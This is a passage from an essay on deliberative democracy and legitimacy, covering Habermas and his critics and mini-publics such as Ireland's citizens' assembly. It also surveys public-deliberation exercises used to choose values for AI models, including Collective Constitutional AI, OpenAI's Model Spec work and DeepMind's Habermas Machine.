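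Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn (2021) reported large changes of opinion among those who attended, especially on the questions that had most divided the parties. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Members of both parties also came to dislike each other less.

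About a year later, Fishkin and other colleagues surveyed both groups again. "Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?" (2024) reports that attendees differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted, and attributes this to a greater interest in politics. This is an impressive effect for a single weekend, but it does not show that people kept the opinions they had gone home with.

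Judging by the control group, something about the weekend probably changed people's minds, but we can't tell what. The voters had read briefing papers, listened to experts and eaten with strangers from the other party. Any of these might have influenced them more than the arguments in their small groups. At Europolis, Gerber and colleagues found that participants changed their opinions more often when people in the discussion justified what they said. That is closer to what Habermas hopes for, although groups that give more reasons may also differ in other ways.

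Sanders would suspect that people defer to whoever speaks best. Kim tested this by checking whether each group's average opinion moved towards the view that its more advantaged members had held at the start. This happened in 48 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on how Kim defined advantage, which is not much more often than expected by chance. Kim also tested whether people moved towards the views of the most vocal members of their group, and found no clear effect on six of the eight questions. People moved towards the vocal members on ranked-choice voting and away from them on a question about a climate programme. Less educated participants did seem to conform more on a wealth tax and a regional minimum income. Overall, though, people's initial opinions were the best predictor of their opinions afterwards.

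So the people who talked most did not usually get their way, at least in a forum with balanced briefing papers and a system for taking turns. Results elsewhere have been worse. Kim cites research on an unstructured public discussion in sub-Saharan Africa, where well-educated group leaders strongly influenced less educated participants. Kim also cites a 2024 study of juries in which jurors of colour changed their minds more often than white jurors, enough to alter verdicts. We cannot tell from these findings whether any particular person gave way because she heard a better argument or for another reason, such as a juror's wish to go home.

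### Agreement is a different result

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups. Each group contained only people from Boulder, a liberal city, or only people from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. In "What Happened on Deliberation Day?" (2007), they report that members of each group agreed more after talking. But the liberals had become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the views of people from the two cities were further apart than before.

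The Boulder groups had become more united because nobody in the room was likely to raise the strongest objections. Anyone who had watched only these groups might have thought they were approaching a norm that everyone could accept. Habermas can easily explain this, since the people on the other side were also affected by these questions but had no part in the conversation. Agreement in a discussion is therefore weak evidence that everyone could accept a norm until one knows who was missing.

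In America in One Room, where the groups were politically mixed, the parties moved closer together but did not reach a consensus, and nobody had asked them to. After the weekend, two in five Republicans still wanted undocumented immigrants to leave before applying. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, points out that Fishkin's polls record what people think but don't let them write proposals together, which is much harder. A participant can privately move two points along a scale without finding a rule that she and her opponents could both accept. These polls are therefore good evidence that discussion can reduce hostility between parties, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can produce the kind of agreement that (U) describes.

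### Can a bad discussion refute the ideal?

An unfair discussion does not refute Habermas's ideal, just as a lying witness does not refute the rule that witnesses should tell the truth. Habermas can use the ideal to explain what went wrong when the only woman in a group spoke for 13 per cent of the time. Experiments and surveys can show what people value but not what they should value, so they cannot decide whether Dora ought to accept (U), or whether Ana's patience with her father belongs to morality or to the good life.

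Experiments can test what Young and Sanders said about actual discussions. So far, they show that advantaged people often speak more but do not reliably persuade the others. How much more they speak depends on the voting rule, the moderator and the mix of people in the group. Experiments also help us judge how well a real agreement indicates what people could freely accept. Karpowitz and colleagues changed who spoke by rolling dice, and in related work they found that groups gave more to the poor when women had more authority. If a dice roll can affect which principle of justice a group prefers, the group's choice is rather weak evidence that the principle is valid.

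Defenders of Habermas ought to specify beforehand what conditions a discussion must meet to count as deliberation, and then accept the disappointing results along with the good ones. If they say the participants were not really deliberating only when they dislike the outcome, they can never learn anything from a forum, even one that goes well.

Sanders raised a further problem that this would not solve. People who move closer to an ideal in one respect may move away from it in another, especially when they start out unequal. Unanimity seems the voting rule closest to discourse ethics, because it gives everyone a veto. When Karpowitz and colleagues had groups decide by unanimity instead of majority rule, a lone woman's share of the talk rose from 13 to 18 per cent, but a lone man's rose from 18 to 29. An organiser who wants everyone to have an equal say would do better to use majority rule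 in groups with one man, even though it lets the women overrule him.

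## When does a procedure make a collective decision legitimate?

An organiser who regrets her voting rule can try another at the next forum, but a parliament's choices matter more because people who disagree with the result must still obey it. German law, for example, requires adult children to help support parents who cannot support themselves. Much like the siblings' Rule 2, it lets courts release a child from this duty if the parent has gravely wronged them. Since 2020, welfare offices have reclaimed the cost of care only from children who earn more than 100,000 euros a year.

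No moral argument could show that an income limit of 100,000 euros is right and one of 95,000 is wrong. Yet a daughter who earns 101,000 euros has to pay, and the state can take the money if she refuses. She may think the limit is too low and still accept that parliament was entitled to set it. A norm is morally valid if it deserves everyone's agreement, while a binding decision is politically legitimate if it has a rightful claim to be followed, even by people who opposed it.

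### Law and morality

Habermas worked out this distinction in his 1992 book on law and democracy. Habermas (1999) looked back on the book in a short essay with the same title, *Between Facts and Norms*. He wrote that legitimacy "must not be assimilated to moral validity", though he did not want to separate law from morality completely.

Unlike lawmaking, moral discourse has no deadline. The siblings can argue about Rule 2 for years, but a parliament that never votes leaves the old law in force, which is also a decision. The state can also enforce its laws, whereas discourse only produces convictions, so the law can reach people like Ben, who ignored calls he knew he should answer. In return, the law requires less of him, since he only has to pay, whatever his motives. But Habermas adds that people must also be able to obey a law out of respect for it, which they can do only if they have reason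 to think it legitimate.

Lawmakers also have to consider several kinds of question at once, and (U) is a test only for the moral ones. Whether to exempt someone like Chloe is a moral question, whether a country wants families or the state to look after old people is partly an ethical one, and whether collecting the contributions would cost more than it raised is a pragmatic one.

This is why Habermas made (D) neutral between morality and law when he widened it in 1992. People apply (D) to moral norms through (U). For laws, he combined (D) with the features of modern law to get the principle of democracy. Under this principle, a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a legally organised process of discussion and lawmaking. This is a looser demand than (U) because citizens may assent for moral, ethical or pragmatic reasons, or because they accept a fair compromise.

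Habermas claims that the democratic procedure is the only source of a law's legitimacy, but also that a legitimate law must not contradict basic moral principles. Finlayson objects that morality then limits legitimacy from outside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas answers that morality enters the law from within, through the basic rights in the constitution. That answer depends on the constitution containing the right ones. If a parliament followed every rule and passed a law making Chloe nurse the man who abused her, Habermas would need to say that something besides the procedure counted against the law. He can admit this and still distinguish legitimacy from moral permissibility, because limits of 95,000 and 100,000 euros may both be morally permissible, and people still need a procedure to choose between them.

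### Rights and self-government

Liberals have usually treated human rights as limits on what a majority may do. Republicans, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, put citizens' self-government first. Habermas argues that neither human rights nor self-government comes first, because each presupposes the other.

Citizens cannot make laws together unless they are free to speak, organise and vote, so these rights are part of democracy rather than a restriction on it. The need for private freedoms, such as choosing a religion or whom to live with, is harder to explain this way. Habermas answers that citizens govern themselves through law, and modern law treats people as holders of individual rights who may do as they like within certain limits. Without people who hold such rights, there would be no legal order, and so no democracy of the kind he has in mind.

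Private rights also depend on political participation. A right to equal treatment has little content until somebody decides which cases are alike. Legislators who have never heard from people like Chloe may assume that all children stand in the same relation to their parents. Habermas concludes that citizens have to take part in politics and argue about their own needs before anyone can protect their private freedom equally.

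Habermas uses (D) and the form of modern law to derive rights to equal liberties, membership of the legal community, legal protection and political participation, and to the living conditions people need to use these rights. Joshua Cohen objects that these premises are too weak to establish so much liberty, since a state could treat everyone as a holder of rights and grant them very few. Habermas's defenders reply that by "the form of modern law" he means all the main features of law in a constitutional democracy. In that case the premises already contained much of the liberty, which was also the problem with deriving (U). Cohen's objection does not undermine the more modest claim that rights and democracy need each other. Voters who risk prison for their opinions cannot govern themselves, and people with rights but no vote depend on their ruler's good will.

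### From public debate to law

Millions of citizens cannot hold a single discussion, so Habermas describes democracy as having two tracks. The first is informal public debate, in which people talk, write, protest and form associations without anyone being in charge. The second consists of parliaments, courts and other bodies that follow formal procedures and can make binding decisions.

Suppose people whose parents abused them form an association, tell journalists their stories and convince much of the public that the law on parental support is cruel. This gives them influence, but they acquire power only when parliament takes up their demand and changes the law, which officials then have to apply. Habermas concedes that power in real democracies often takes a very different route. For example, the owners of care homes may speak to the minister before the association has begun its campaign.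 William Scheuerman adds that Habermas never explains in detail where or how public opinion turns into official power. This gap is serious because politicians can listen to an association for years without acting.

On some questions, no answer is equally good for everybody. Taxpayers without elderly parents want a low income limit, families with a parent in care want a high one, and neither side is necessarily mistaken. Habermas allows them to bargain, as long as the terms are fair. In the 1992 book, he requires that everyone does better than without an agreement, that nobody takes the benefits without contributing, and that nobody puts in more than they get out. The parties must also have equal chances to put pressure on one another. Ben could not then exploit his father's much greater need for a deal.

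Parliaments usually end a debate with a majority vote. For Habermas, the vote interrupts the discussion without settling who was right. The minority gives way for now and may keep trying to convince the others. The majority's decision can be presumed reasonable because people argued about it beforehand and can return to it later.

This defence of majority rule is weaker when a decision is hard to undo. If parliament floods a valley to build a reservoir, the next parliament cannot give the villagers back their homes. The defence is also weaker when the same group has lost every vote for fifty years.

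### Six conditions

Habermas's account implies at least six conditions for judging a procedure, though he did not draw them up as a checklist. The last column of the table gives an imagined example of how a parliament might break each condition when making a law on supporting parents.

| Condition | What to ask | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Can everyone whom the decision binds take part, or choose someone to represent them? | Foreign residents have to pay but cannot vote |
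| Equal chances to speak | Can all of them raise a topic, object and get a hearing? | A committee hears care-home owners but no family carers |
| Freedom from manipulation | Do people decide without threats, bribes or deception? | The ministry hides its forecast of the costs |
| Real influence | Can what people say change the result? | Ministers settle the bill before they consult anyone |
| Public reasons | Do those who decide give reasons that others can examine and dispute? | The minister says only that the matter is closed |
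| Power to reopen | Can the losers challenge the decision and get it changed? | Parliament forbids any amendment for thirty years |

The first condition refers to the people a decision binds, whereas (D) refers to everyone it affects. The German law affects carers from Poland who work for German families, but it does not require the carers to pay anything. They may have a strong moral claim to a hearing, but the daughter who earns 101,000 euros has a further claim, because the state will use force against her if she refuses to pay.

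Procedures usually meet these conditions to some degree, so legitimacy is also a matter of degree. But a procedure that does very well on one condition may still fail because of another. If ministers consult a thousand families after making up their minds, for example, the families have plenty of chances to speak but no influence on the decision.

### Must a procedure also tend to get things right?

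The American philosopher David Estlund thinks a procedure needs more than fairness to make a decision legitimate. In Estlund (1997), *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, he imagines citizens who discuss a question thoroughly and then choose at random among the proposals that still have some support. The draw is fair because every proposal has the same chance, yet hardly anyone would feel much obligation to obey the result. Estlund concludes that people care about voting partly because they expect voters to choose better than chance would.

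A defender of fair procedures can reply that a vote, unlike a coin flip, tends to select what most people think best. People may value that as a way of sharing power, whether or not the majority is wise. This is a good reply, and a coin flip does fail the condition of real influence. But the reply doesn't explain why people should deliberate before they vote. Estlund answers that if they deliberate so that better reasons win, they are already judging the procedure by whether its results are good.

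He makes the same point about theories that compare real decisions with what people would agree to in an ideal speech situation, because the ideal conversation is a standard outside the real one. This applies to Habermas, who says that a democratic procedure justifies presuming that its results are rationally acceptable. Habermas is therefore less of a pure proceduralist than he sometimes sounds.

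Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, defends a more purely procedural view. She holds that a decision is legitimate if the process was politically fair and also epistemically fair, meaning fair in how it treats people as sources of knowledge. On her view, citizens can tell which laws are legitimate without knowing which are correct. It is less clear what they would mean by saying that a fair process had reached the wrong decision.

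Estlund calls his view epistemic proceduralism and explains it by comparing democracy with trial by jury. A jailer may not free a prisoner whom a jury has properly convicted, even if he believes she is innocent. Juries make mistakes, but their verdicts bind him partly because trials are much better than chance at separating the guilty from the innocent. If jurors drew lots, he would have little reason to respect the verdict. Laws can likewise bind people who rightly think them mistaken. Rousseau expected outvoted citizens to conclude that they were wrong about what the community willed, but Estlund asks them only to comply, even if they still disagree.

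This raises the question of why the wisest people should not rule. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On his view, an expert on justice could claim authority only if no one with a reasonable point of view could reject her claim to expertise, and people reasonably disagree about who the experts are. He disregards some objections, such as those that rest on the belief that one race should rule the others.

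Nobody can easily check whether parliaments do better than chance, which is a difficulty for Estlund. DNA evidence sometimes shows that a jury convicted the wrong man, but to count the laws a parliament got wrong, people would need to agree on what justice requires, which is often what divided them. A more practical lesson is to add a question to the six conditions about whether participants had accurate information and enough time to use it. People who disagree about justice can still agree that hiding a forecast makes a bad law more likely.

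### Does consensus hide exclusion?

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe would ask who decides which objections to disregard. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, she argues that conflict is a permanent part of politics. In her view, every agreement reflects the balance of power at the time and leaves somebody out, and calling it a rational consensus makes the exclusion harder to see. If every party supports the law on parental support in the name of family solidarity, for example, Chloe can hardly object without seeming to be against families.

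Mouffe wants opponents to accept one another's right to fight for their views, and so to treat one another as adversaries instead of enemies to be destroyed. She calls this "agonistic pluralism", from the Greek word for a contest. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she says citizens must be able to choose between real alternatives.

Habermas also expects citizens to go on disagreeing. In his *Commentary on Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts* (Habermas, 2020), he says that public debate should supply voters with well-argued competing opinions, and that its quality does not depend on whether people reach a consensus. He thinks citizens need only a background agreement on the constitution, without which they could not settle their disputes by voting. Mouffe accepts that democracy needs some consensus on its basic values and institutions, so the two are closer on everyday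 politics than her criticism suggests. But Habermas thinks all citizens could accept the background agreement for good reasons, while Mouffe thinks it will always draw a line between "us" and "them".

Mouffe gives people a good reason to be suspicious when everybody agrees. An assembly can respond to that suspicion by publishing its minority's arguments, which makes it easier for others to continue the dispute. But if some exclusion is unavoidable, Chloe needs a way to show that hers is unjust, and Habermas helps her more with this than Mouffe does. Under his conditions, she can object that the law binds her even though nobody gave her a hearing.

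### Lafont's case against handing decisions to a mini-public

Suppose parliament now lets 100 citizens chosen by lot decide the future of the law on parental support. They hear from experts and carers, deliberate for six weekends, and vote 65 to 35 to abolish the law. Such a group is called a mini-public, and some theorists would make its decision binding. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks this would make the political system less democratic.

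Supporters of such proposals say that a mini-public both mirrors the population and filters raw opinions into considered ones. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that supporters cannot rely on both claims. If the 100 should decide because they judge well, it does not matter whether they resemble the population, and a panel of experts might judge better. Nor can their resemblance to the population justify letting them decide, because they were a fair sample of public opinion when they arrived, but six weekends have changed their minds and the public has not heard what they heard. Lafont thinks that if they now claimed to speak for the people, they would be usurping the people's voice.

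Lafont's central objection in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) is to what she calls blind deference. People defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have reached themselves, given their own values and the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who chooses a party because she knows roughly what it stands for does not, even if she knows little about the details of policy. Lafont adds that people do not govern themselves merely because they chose to defer. For example, citizens who freely appoint a dictator do not live in a democracy while he rules, even if they may dismiss him later.

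Lafont also thinks that such shortcuts fail in practice. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed giving control of criminal sentencing to a commission that would include experts and people representative of the public, because he feared that politicians would win votes by demanding harsher punishments after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that informing a commission leaves voters as easy to inflame as before. In her view, European politicians could not easily bring back the death penalty, because most citizens have firmly rejected it.

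Habermas agrees with her that a sample cannot replace the decisions of the whole electorate.

### The best defence of mini-publics

Lafont goes too far when she says that citizens have no more reason to think a mini-public's majority shares their values than to think its minority does. This seems wrong for someone who doesn't know where she would stand. If 65 out of 100 randomly chosen people decided to abolish the law after studying it, she has some reason to think that she probably would have too. Lafont herself accepts, in reply to the political theorist Robert Goodin, that deferring to a majority is not blind if a person does it because it gives her the best chance of getting her way.

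This argument doesn't help people who know they differ from most of the sample in a way that matters. A devout man who regards supporting his parents as a sacred duty can be fairly sure he would have voted with the 35. Lafont also points out that if voters without an opinion followed the mini-public in a referendum, support might rise from 65 to 80 per cent. The losing side would then face a large majority, many of whom had never considered its arguments.

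A better defence starts from the faults of the alternatives. Volunteers at public meetings tend to be richer and better educated than other citizens, and parties may neglect people who rarely vote. Selection by lot can include such people, as Lafont acknowledges. A mini-public also need not make the final decision. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a blog post in favour of lawmaking by lot, suggests pairing a chamber of randomly chosen citizens with an elected one. The public could then examine a bill before the elected chamber voted on it. Voters would keep some control, but only if the elected chamber could reject bills in practice.

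Lafont supports mini-publics that help the rest of the public to decide. A minority can use one to challenge a settled majority by showing that ordinary people adopted the minority's view after hearing the arguments. She also welcomes Ronald van Crombrugge's proposal that citizens should be able to call an assembly and choose what it examines. Parliament would have to consider the proposals that the assembly endorsed. The assembly could stop a proposal from going further, but it would use this power on the citizens' behalf. The Flemish parliament voted down a bill to set up such a system, and Lafont expects politicians elsewhere to be just as unwilling to share power.

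Ireland has shown how a mini-public can fit into a larger procedure. In 2016 its parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge, which spent five weekends on the constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's recommendations, which bound neither parliament nor voters. The government then called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban.

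The assembly alone would have failed the condition of inclusion, because almost everyone the decision would bind was absent, but the referendum made up for that. The members also had real influence, because parliament had promised to respond to their report and had the authority to act on it. The members of a mini-public cannot make a decision legitimate by deliberating well if the organiser may ignore them or has no right to make the decision.

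## How has public deliberation been used to choose values for AI?

Ireland's assembly could influence the law because parliament had promised to respond to it. Companies that train AI models usually decide for themselves how the models should behave, but since 2023 several have consulted people outside the company. Most of these people voted on statements or ranked answers alone. Only a few of the consultations had participants discuss the questions with one another.

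### How a written value shapes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The resulting model may continue a conversation kindly or viciously, so developers train it further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters preferred. The raters' values shape the model's behavior without anyone having to write those values down.

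Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to make the values explicit in a list of instructions called the constitution. In training, for example, a model might be asked by a woman whether she owes her father any money. It writes one answer telling her that children must honour their parents, and another setting out the law and the arguments on each side. An AI model compares the two under an instruction from the constitution, such as to choose the more objective response, and selects the second. The developer uses many such comparisons to adjust the model towards answers that fit the instructions.

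*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this approach as easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of hired raters. The approach also lets people outside the company supply some of the instructions.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited Americans to choose values for AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

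Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They could not reply to one another. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution could not satisfy, such as keeping the model up to date with the news.

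The researchers then sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares to get a score. If 90 per cent of each group agreed, the statement scored 0.81. If 95 per cent of one group agreed but only half of the other, it scored 0.475. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, which meant about 85 per cent support in each group for a statement equally popular in both.

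*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this a kind of majority rule. The threshold was much stricter than a majority, and it stopped the larger group from outvoting the smaller. But it did not protect people whose objection was shared by only a small minority of each group. If a tenth of each group rejected a statement for a reason as good as Chloe's, the statement would still pass easily, and nobody would hear the reason. Under (U), that reason could be enough to defeat the statement.

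The researchers, not the participants, turned the statements into training text. They merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. They stopped at 95 separate ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each of these steps involved judgement and could have made the text less faithful to what people wanted.

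About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to encourage good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's tended to discourage bad behaviour. Agreement among participants was surprisingly high. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. That may partly be because the statements were so general. Few people object to an AI model being respectful, but they may disagree about whether a particular blunt answer is disrespectful.

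The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which means it would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. This lead was only just statistically significant. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

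These differences fit the two texts, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, reports that nobody had yet investigated whether models follow individual principles. Participants also never said how to resolve conflicts between principles, so the model had to make those trade-offs without their guidance.

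The model trained on the public's principles was an experiment, and Anthropic kept control of the constitution for its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

### Exercises in which people discussed the questions

Meta, the owner of Facebook, came closer to deliberation with its community forums, which it organised with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. The first, in 2022, was about bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a forum on chatbots. They followed the format of Fishkin's deliberative polls, meeting online in small groups to discuss how chatbots should give advice and how closely chatbots should resemble people. In each country, most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to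 a chatbot.

Participants could give one another reasons, which the Americans on Polis could not. But they responded to proposals the organisers had written, their answers did not become training text, and Meta decided what to do with the results.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten outside teams 100,000 dollars each to design procedures for public input. Their methods included video discussions between strangers, collections of model cases like those in law, and software that drafts statements to represent a range of opinions. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams, found that they shared several mostly unspoken assumptions, and recommended trying other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

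OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on an assembly in June 2023. According to a transcript published by PDIS, a digital office of the Taiwanese government, 1,000 Americans ranked competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. Their answers helped set the agenda for an online deliberative forum.

### Asking which value is wiser in a given situation

One of the ten teams, the Meaning Alignment Institute, developed moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman described in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). They thought that a general principle such as "be respectful" gives a model too little guidance, and that votes on contested issues mostly record which side people are on. So they asked what a model should pay attention to in a particular conversation.

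For example, a chatbot might show a participant Chloe's message and ask how an AI model ought to respond. The participant says it should tell her to honour her father. The chatbot asks what he hopes this would achieve, and he explains that people often regret letting a relationship end in anger. From his answers, the chatbot writes a short card listing what to look for, such as whether Chloe still wants any contact and what she might later regret. Another participant's card is about whether Chloe feels safe enough to decide freely.

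Other participants then read a story about someone who used to follow the first card in such conversations and now follows the second, and say whether this person has become wiser. If most agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. Together, the arrows form a network called the moral graph. In that situation, a model should use the cards the arrows lead to.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three contested questions, one of them from a girl considering an abortion. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if it did not favour their own value. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although the researchers gave these women no extra weight.

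This deals with two weaknesses of the vote on Polis by recording something about why people hold a view and by allowing a value to win in one situation and lose in another. A person can also learn from someone else's card, as Ana learned from Chloe. But nobody can question the person who wrote a card, and judging one value wiser than another is different from giving a reason the other person has to answer. The study also ended with a graph and did not train a model on it.

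### OpenAI's work on the Model Spec

In 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The company said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it had drawn on its existing documentation, research and experience.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's largest published attempt to compare the Model Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each looked at 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. They did not read the whole Model Spec or talk to one another.

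To make the comparison, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political and sexual content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI concedes, the Model Spec leaves much open and a different AI model might have applied it differently.

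OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the document closer to participants' views. In one approach, an AI model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it matched participants' views more closely. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed some things the AI model missed, such as what participants wanted when a user hinted at suicide.

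OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor such content to particular groups or individuals, but OpenAI refused because this could help people run large-scale, targeted political campaigns. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

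OpenAI may well have been right about targeted campaigns. Someone who ranks four answers to one request has little reason to think about what happens when a million people make the same request. A discussion might have raised this, and (U) explicitly requires people to consider the effects of everyone following a norm. OpenAI's staff considered these effects after the public had finished, and the participants could not respond. OpenAI also did not show them the final proposals, so it could not be sure it had understood their views.

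In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria that these participants had used to judge answers to 986 requests. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid moral comment, and others wanted it to point out the harm to women. One version of the data includes all the criteria. A shorter version includes up to four highly rated criteria per request that do not conflict with one another, and the researchers warn that this version often reflects the dominant views.

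Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the study. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The criteria therefore capture part of what people want. The researchers present them as a tool for examining disagreement and comparing models, and do not claim that the criteria state the correct values.

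### Who wrote the current documents?

Employees have written most of the text that companies now use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company may comment or propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments approve the final version. They also consider public criticism, feedback forms and the collective alignment work.

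OpenAI says its staff often reach real consensus, especially when they have to write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is closer to a practical discourse than anything OpenAI asked of the public in 2025, because employees can object to one another's reasons and propose different wording. But hardly any of the people the models affect work at OpenAI.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Its main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, and several colleagues wrote or revised parts. They asked for comments from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology, and from earlier Claude models. The constitution is a long essay that gives reasons for most of its guidance to Claude, unlike the list of short instructions that the public helped write in 2023. Readers can dispute those reasons,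 but Anthropic decides whether to revise the text.

A model might not follow such a document even if the procedure for writing it were perfect. OpenAI says that training can lag behind its Model Spec, accidentally teach the model something inconsistent with it, or produce correct answers for reasons that would lead to mistakes in new situations.

### The Habermas Machine

In the exercises so far, staff or researchers turned many people's opinions into a single text. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that does this with language models and named it after Habermas. They tested it on questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and not on the values of AI. But a company could use a similar system to draft an AI constitution.

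Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had people take part in groups of about five. For each question, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph that gives an opinion and usually some reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election.
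4. Members see the most successful drafts and rank them, and the winner becomes the first group statement.
5. Each member privately criticises this statement.
6. The system drafts new statements in the light of the criticisms, and members rank these too.
7. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The third step uses a voting rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The second model gives the system much of its advantage. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

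The whole study involved 5,734 people in Britain, most of them recruited online without any attempt to represent the population. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to write statements for the other five. These mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Group members preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent.

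The machine's lead was modest, and the people who wrote the competing statements were not professionals. The comparison also left out the round of criticism. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative. Tessler and colleagues list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages in their summary, but in the detailed results the judges' ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements were fair summaries or included the minority's view.

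The round of criticism helped. In three further sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might like a text better just because they had worked on it, so the researchers gave another 245 people some revisions that ignored their criticisms. These participants ranked them below revisions that took the criticisms into account.

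### Did the groups become less divided?

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. After using the system, groups scored about eight points higher on average, roughly as if one person in a group of five had joined the majority in one discussion out of five. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

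In 75 groups whose members only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, agreement stayed about the same. The human mediators may have brought people together too, since views also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. The benefit may therefore come from mediation in general more than from AI.

The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and the machine's first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36 per cent. Members' views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In a group of five, Chloe might see her objection included in the final text even though fewer people shared it than before.

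In April and May 2023 the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the experts who usually address a citizens' assembly. On five questions, the views of people in different groups tended to move in the same direction.

| Position | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) |
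|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75 | 80 |

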